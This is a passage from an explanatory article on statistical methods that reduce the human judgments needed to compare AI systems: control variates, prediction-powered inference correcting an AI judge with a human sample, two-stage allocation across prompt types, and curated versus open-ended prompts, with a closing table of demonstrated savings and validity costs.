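Dividing the old variance by the new one gives the data efficiency, which is how many ordinary judgments each judgment is now worth:

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_f^2}.$$

If people disagree about an answer as much as answers differ from one another ($\gamma=1$), a score with a correlation of 0.5 saves 12.5% of the judgments, and one with a perfect correlation saves only 50%.

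*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) derived this formula and proved that no unbiased method using the same automatic score can do better without stronger assumptions. In tests on news summaries and answers to questions, the method saved 7% to 13% of the human judgments. The savings were limited partly because the scores correlated weakly with those judgments. For one question-answering system, a common measure of word overlap had a correlation of only 0.31 with people's judgments of individual answers, although it ranked whole systems well.

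Rater noise also limited the savings. Without it, the same scores would have saved about 30% to 41%. Chaganty and colleagues also estimate that perfect scores would have saved 58% to 86%, but this is too high because their "perfect" score was the average of the same two or three judgments it had to predict, so it also predicted some of their noise. Their formula and noise estimates imply that perfect scores would have saved about 45% to 74%.

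Giving raters a better task can reduce the noise. When people edited a summary to fix it instead of rating its overall quality, $\gamma$ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. But an edit cost about $0.40 and a rating $0.15, so editing saves money only if it cuts the number of summaries needed by more than 60%. Editing also measures something slightly different from overall quality.

Wei and colleagues applied the formula to translation ratings. For crowdworkers' ratings from 2021, a perfectly correlated score would make each judgment worth 1.3 ordinary ones, and a score with a correlation of 0.5 would make it worth 1.06. They also list gains of about three to four times for professional English-to-German ratings, but these can't be right, because their own noise estimates give 2.1 for a perfectly correlated score and 1.15 for a correlation of 0.5.

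For the invented company, a perfect score would remove the variation between prompts but not the variation between raters. With 30 raters, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) would fall from 10.2 to 8.8 points of net win rate, about the same as if 60 raters shared the judgments. A score with a correlation of 0.5 would lower the MDE only to 9.8 points.

### Correcting an AI judge with a human sample

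Prediction-powered inference is a more general version of this method, and researchers now use it with AI judges. The judge compares the two systems on a large set of prompts, and people compare them on a random part of that set. If $Y$ is a human verdict and $F$ the judge's verdict on the same prompt, the estimate is

$$\hat D=\lambda\,\overline{F}_{\text{judge only}}+\overline{(Y-\lambda F)}_{\text{human and judge}}.$$

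The first term averages the judge's verdicts on prompts that no person saw. The second corrects that average by the mean gap between people and the judge. The analyst chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the variance, and a value of zero would ignore the judge. A biased judge doesn't bias the estimate, because its bias cancels between the two terms. The bias cancels only if people judge a random sample of the prompts. If the company sent them the hardest cases, the correction would be wrong for the rest unless the analysis accounted for how the prompts were selected.

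Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, worked out the saving for a paired comparison. If $L$ prompts have human scores, $U$ have only automatic ones, and $r$ is the correlation between the human and automatic score differences, the share of human judgments saved is

$$\frac{U}{L+U}\,r^2.$$

In tests on six sets of translation ratings from 2022 to 2024, a typical automatic score would save about 3% to 6% of the human judgments. The scores' correlations with the difference between two systems' human ratings averaged 0.17 to 0.25 in size, depending on the set. The best score on the English-to-German set would save about 15.5%. The scores predicted people's ratings of a single system better, with average correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. Pairing probably explains the gap, because comparing two systems on the same text already removes the effect of the text's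 difficulty, which automatic scores can predict.

The human sample is essential even when the AI judge is good. When Gao and colleagues used only an AI judge's scores, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. After correction with the human sample, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

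But the human sample can't be tiny. In simulations with 20 human-scored prompts, the standard test had a false-alarm rate of up to 12.3% instead of the intended 5%, mainly because it estimates several variances and $\lambda$ from very little data. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences to see what chance would produce, stayed close to 5%, but it assumes the differences are symmetric around their average.

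There is less evidence for people's choices between assistants. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged about 55,000 comparisons from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and agreed with the human voters 68% of the time. If there were no ties and wins and losses were evenly split, that agreement would imply a correlation of 0.37, which would reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most 13%. This reduction is calculated, not measured, and agreement would probably be lower for two similar systems.

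An automated judge would have to agree with human raters about 85% of the time to halve the number of human judgments needed, and people may not agree that often with one another. If two people's verdicts on the same pair of answers have a correlation of 0.3, they agree only 65% of the time. A judge that perfectly predicted the average person's verdict would then reduce the number of human judgments needed by 30%.

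Researchers have also used the method to rank many models. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues found in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* that an AI judge's verdicts alone ranked some models incorrectly. Adding a few human verdicts fixed the errors but left more uncertainty about each model's rank than a full set of human verdicts did. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to platforms that use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next, which most earlier methods don't allow for.

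### Dividing judgments among types of prompt

The company could also spend more judgments on the types of prompt where the systems differ most. Lee compares such strategies with proportional allocation, which gives each type the same share of judgments as it has of the traffic. He proves that in the worst case no other allocation can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof uses the case where the entire difference between the systems lies in whichever type has the fewest judgments relative to its share of traffic. Proportional allocation avoids this weakness because every type has the same number of judgments relative to its share.

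Lee concludes that allocating ratings cleverly can't make up for a study's low power when the difference is spread over many types of prompt. The theorem doesn't fully support this, because it allows for a constant-factor improvement, which could easily include a saving of 20% or 30%. It also measures the difference by the average squared margin, so a preference for the candidate on one type and for the baseline on another add up, whereas they would offset each other in the average preference, which the company wants to know.

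He also proves that a two-stage procedure can do better when a few types contain most of the difference. The company first collects a few judgments on every type and keeps the 10% to 30% of types with the largest margins in either direction. It then spends the remaining budget on those types and uses only the new judgments in the test. However, Lee recommends screening with at least 30 judgments per type, which for 20 types is 600 judgments, a third of the company's budget.

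When Lee replayed the procedure on existing votes, it didn't improve average power in Chatbot Arena and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, average power across 15 pairs of models rose from 6.7% to 8.1%, still barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. Most pairs showed no gain, and the largest gain was 17.5 percentage points.

A more serious problem is that the procedure can favour the wrong system. In the earlier example, the candidate leads overall but trails by 35 points on sensitive prompts, the largest margin in either direction. Screening would send the remaining judgments to those prompts, and the final test would favour the baseline.

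The company can avoid this by judging both ordinary and sensitive prompts, fixing their shares in advance and weighting the results by traffic. But this adds little power, because in this example fixing the shares removes only about 3% of the variance of a single judgment. Wei and colleagues point out that sampling prompt types in fixed proportions is a special case of control variates, so the same limits apply.

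### Curated prompts and open-ended prompts

Lee argues that curated prompts make differences easier to detect because they reduce noise. For the same pairs of models, the median variance of win rates between prompts was about 1.5 times as high in Chatbot Arena (0.102) as in the curated MT-Bench (0.066).

This comparison doesn't establish that curation reduced the noise. With a single vote per pair, an Arena prompt's win rate is either 0% or 100%. MT-Bench has several votes per question, and averaging them brings the win rates closer together. If each question had two votes with a correlation of 0.3, averaging alone would produce a ratio of about 1.5, even if people's preferences varied equally in both datasets.

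Lee also compares the datasets at equal sample sizes. With 50 judgments, the typical difference was 6.6 standard errors from zero in MT-Bench and 3.9 in Arena. But the MT-Bench figure doesn't fit his median margin of 28.5 points, which would give about 4.9. The Arena figure also seems to include many pairs that aren't in his main analysis, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from curation.

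Choosing prompts that separate the systems can increase power, but the comparison then measures the lead on those prompts rather than on all prompts. The company's engineers expect the candidate's whole lead to come from the quarter of prompts where the new method changes the answers. If raters see only those prompts, the company has to convert its smallest effect size of interest (SESOI), because a 10-point lead overall corresponds to a 40-point lead on that quarter. Detecting 40 points with 20% ties takes only about 40 independent judgments, compared with 628 for 10 points.

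This saving is legitimate if the company knows what share of traffic the changed prompts make up and is right that raters favour neither system on the others. It can be sure that raters have no preference only when the two answers are identical, which is rare for long answers. If the candidate actually trails by 4 points on the supposedly unchanged prompts, its overall lead is 3 points smaller than estimated, and the study can't detect this.

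A general benchmark doesn't allow such a conversion, because nobody knows what share of the company's traffic resembles the benchmark's questions. Lee warns that margins from curated tests may not apply to open-ended use. He recommends open-ended prompts for realism and curated ones for comparing methods on a limited budget. That seems right for a researcher testing whether a method improves a particular skill. But the company's threshold depends on what its users gain, so its final comparison should use prompts from its own traffic.

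### Savings and costs compared

The table ranks the methods by the savings researchers have demonstrated. The first three figures come from translations, summaries and short answers, and could differ for side-by-side choices between assistants.

| Method | Demonstrated saving | Cost in validity |
|---|---|---|
| Three planned looks, probably with futility stopping | 18% of judgments, or 27–28% at three times the budget (simulated) | Less power for small differences, and exaggerated estimates after an early stop |
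| Prediction-powered inference | About 15% with the best score on one dataset, typically 3–6% | Too many false alarms with very few human judgments, unless the analyst uses a permutation test |
| Control variates for a single system | 7–13% | Little, if people judge a random sample |
| Two-stage choice of prompt types | None in Chatbot Arena, and 1.4 percentage points of power in MT-Bench | The result applies only to the selected types and can favour the wrong system |
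| Tests valid at any time | None measured on human choices | None for false alarms if the bets allow for repeated raters, but less power than a fixed test of the same size |
| Curated prompts | Unclear, but potentially large | The question changes, and the SESOI may be impossible to convert |
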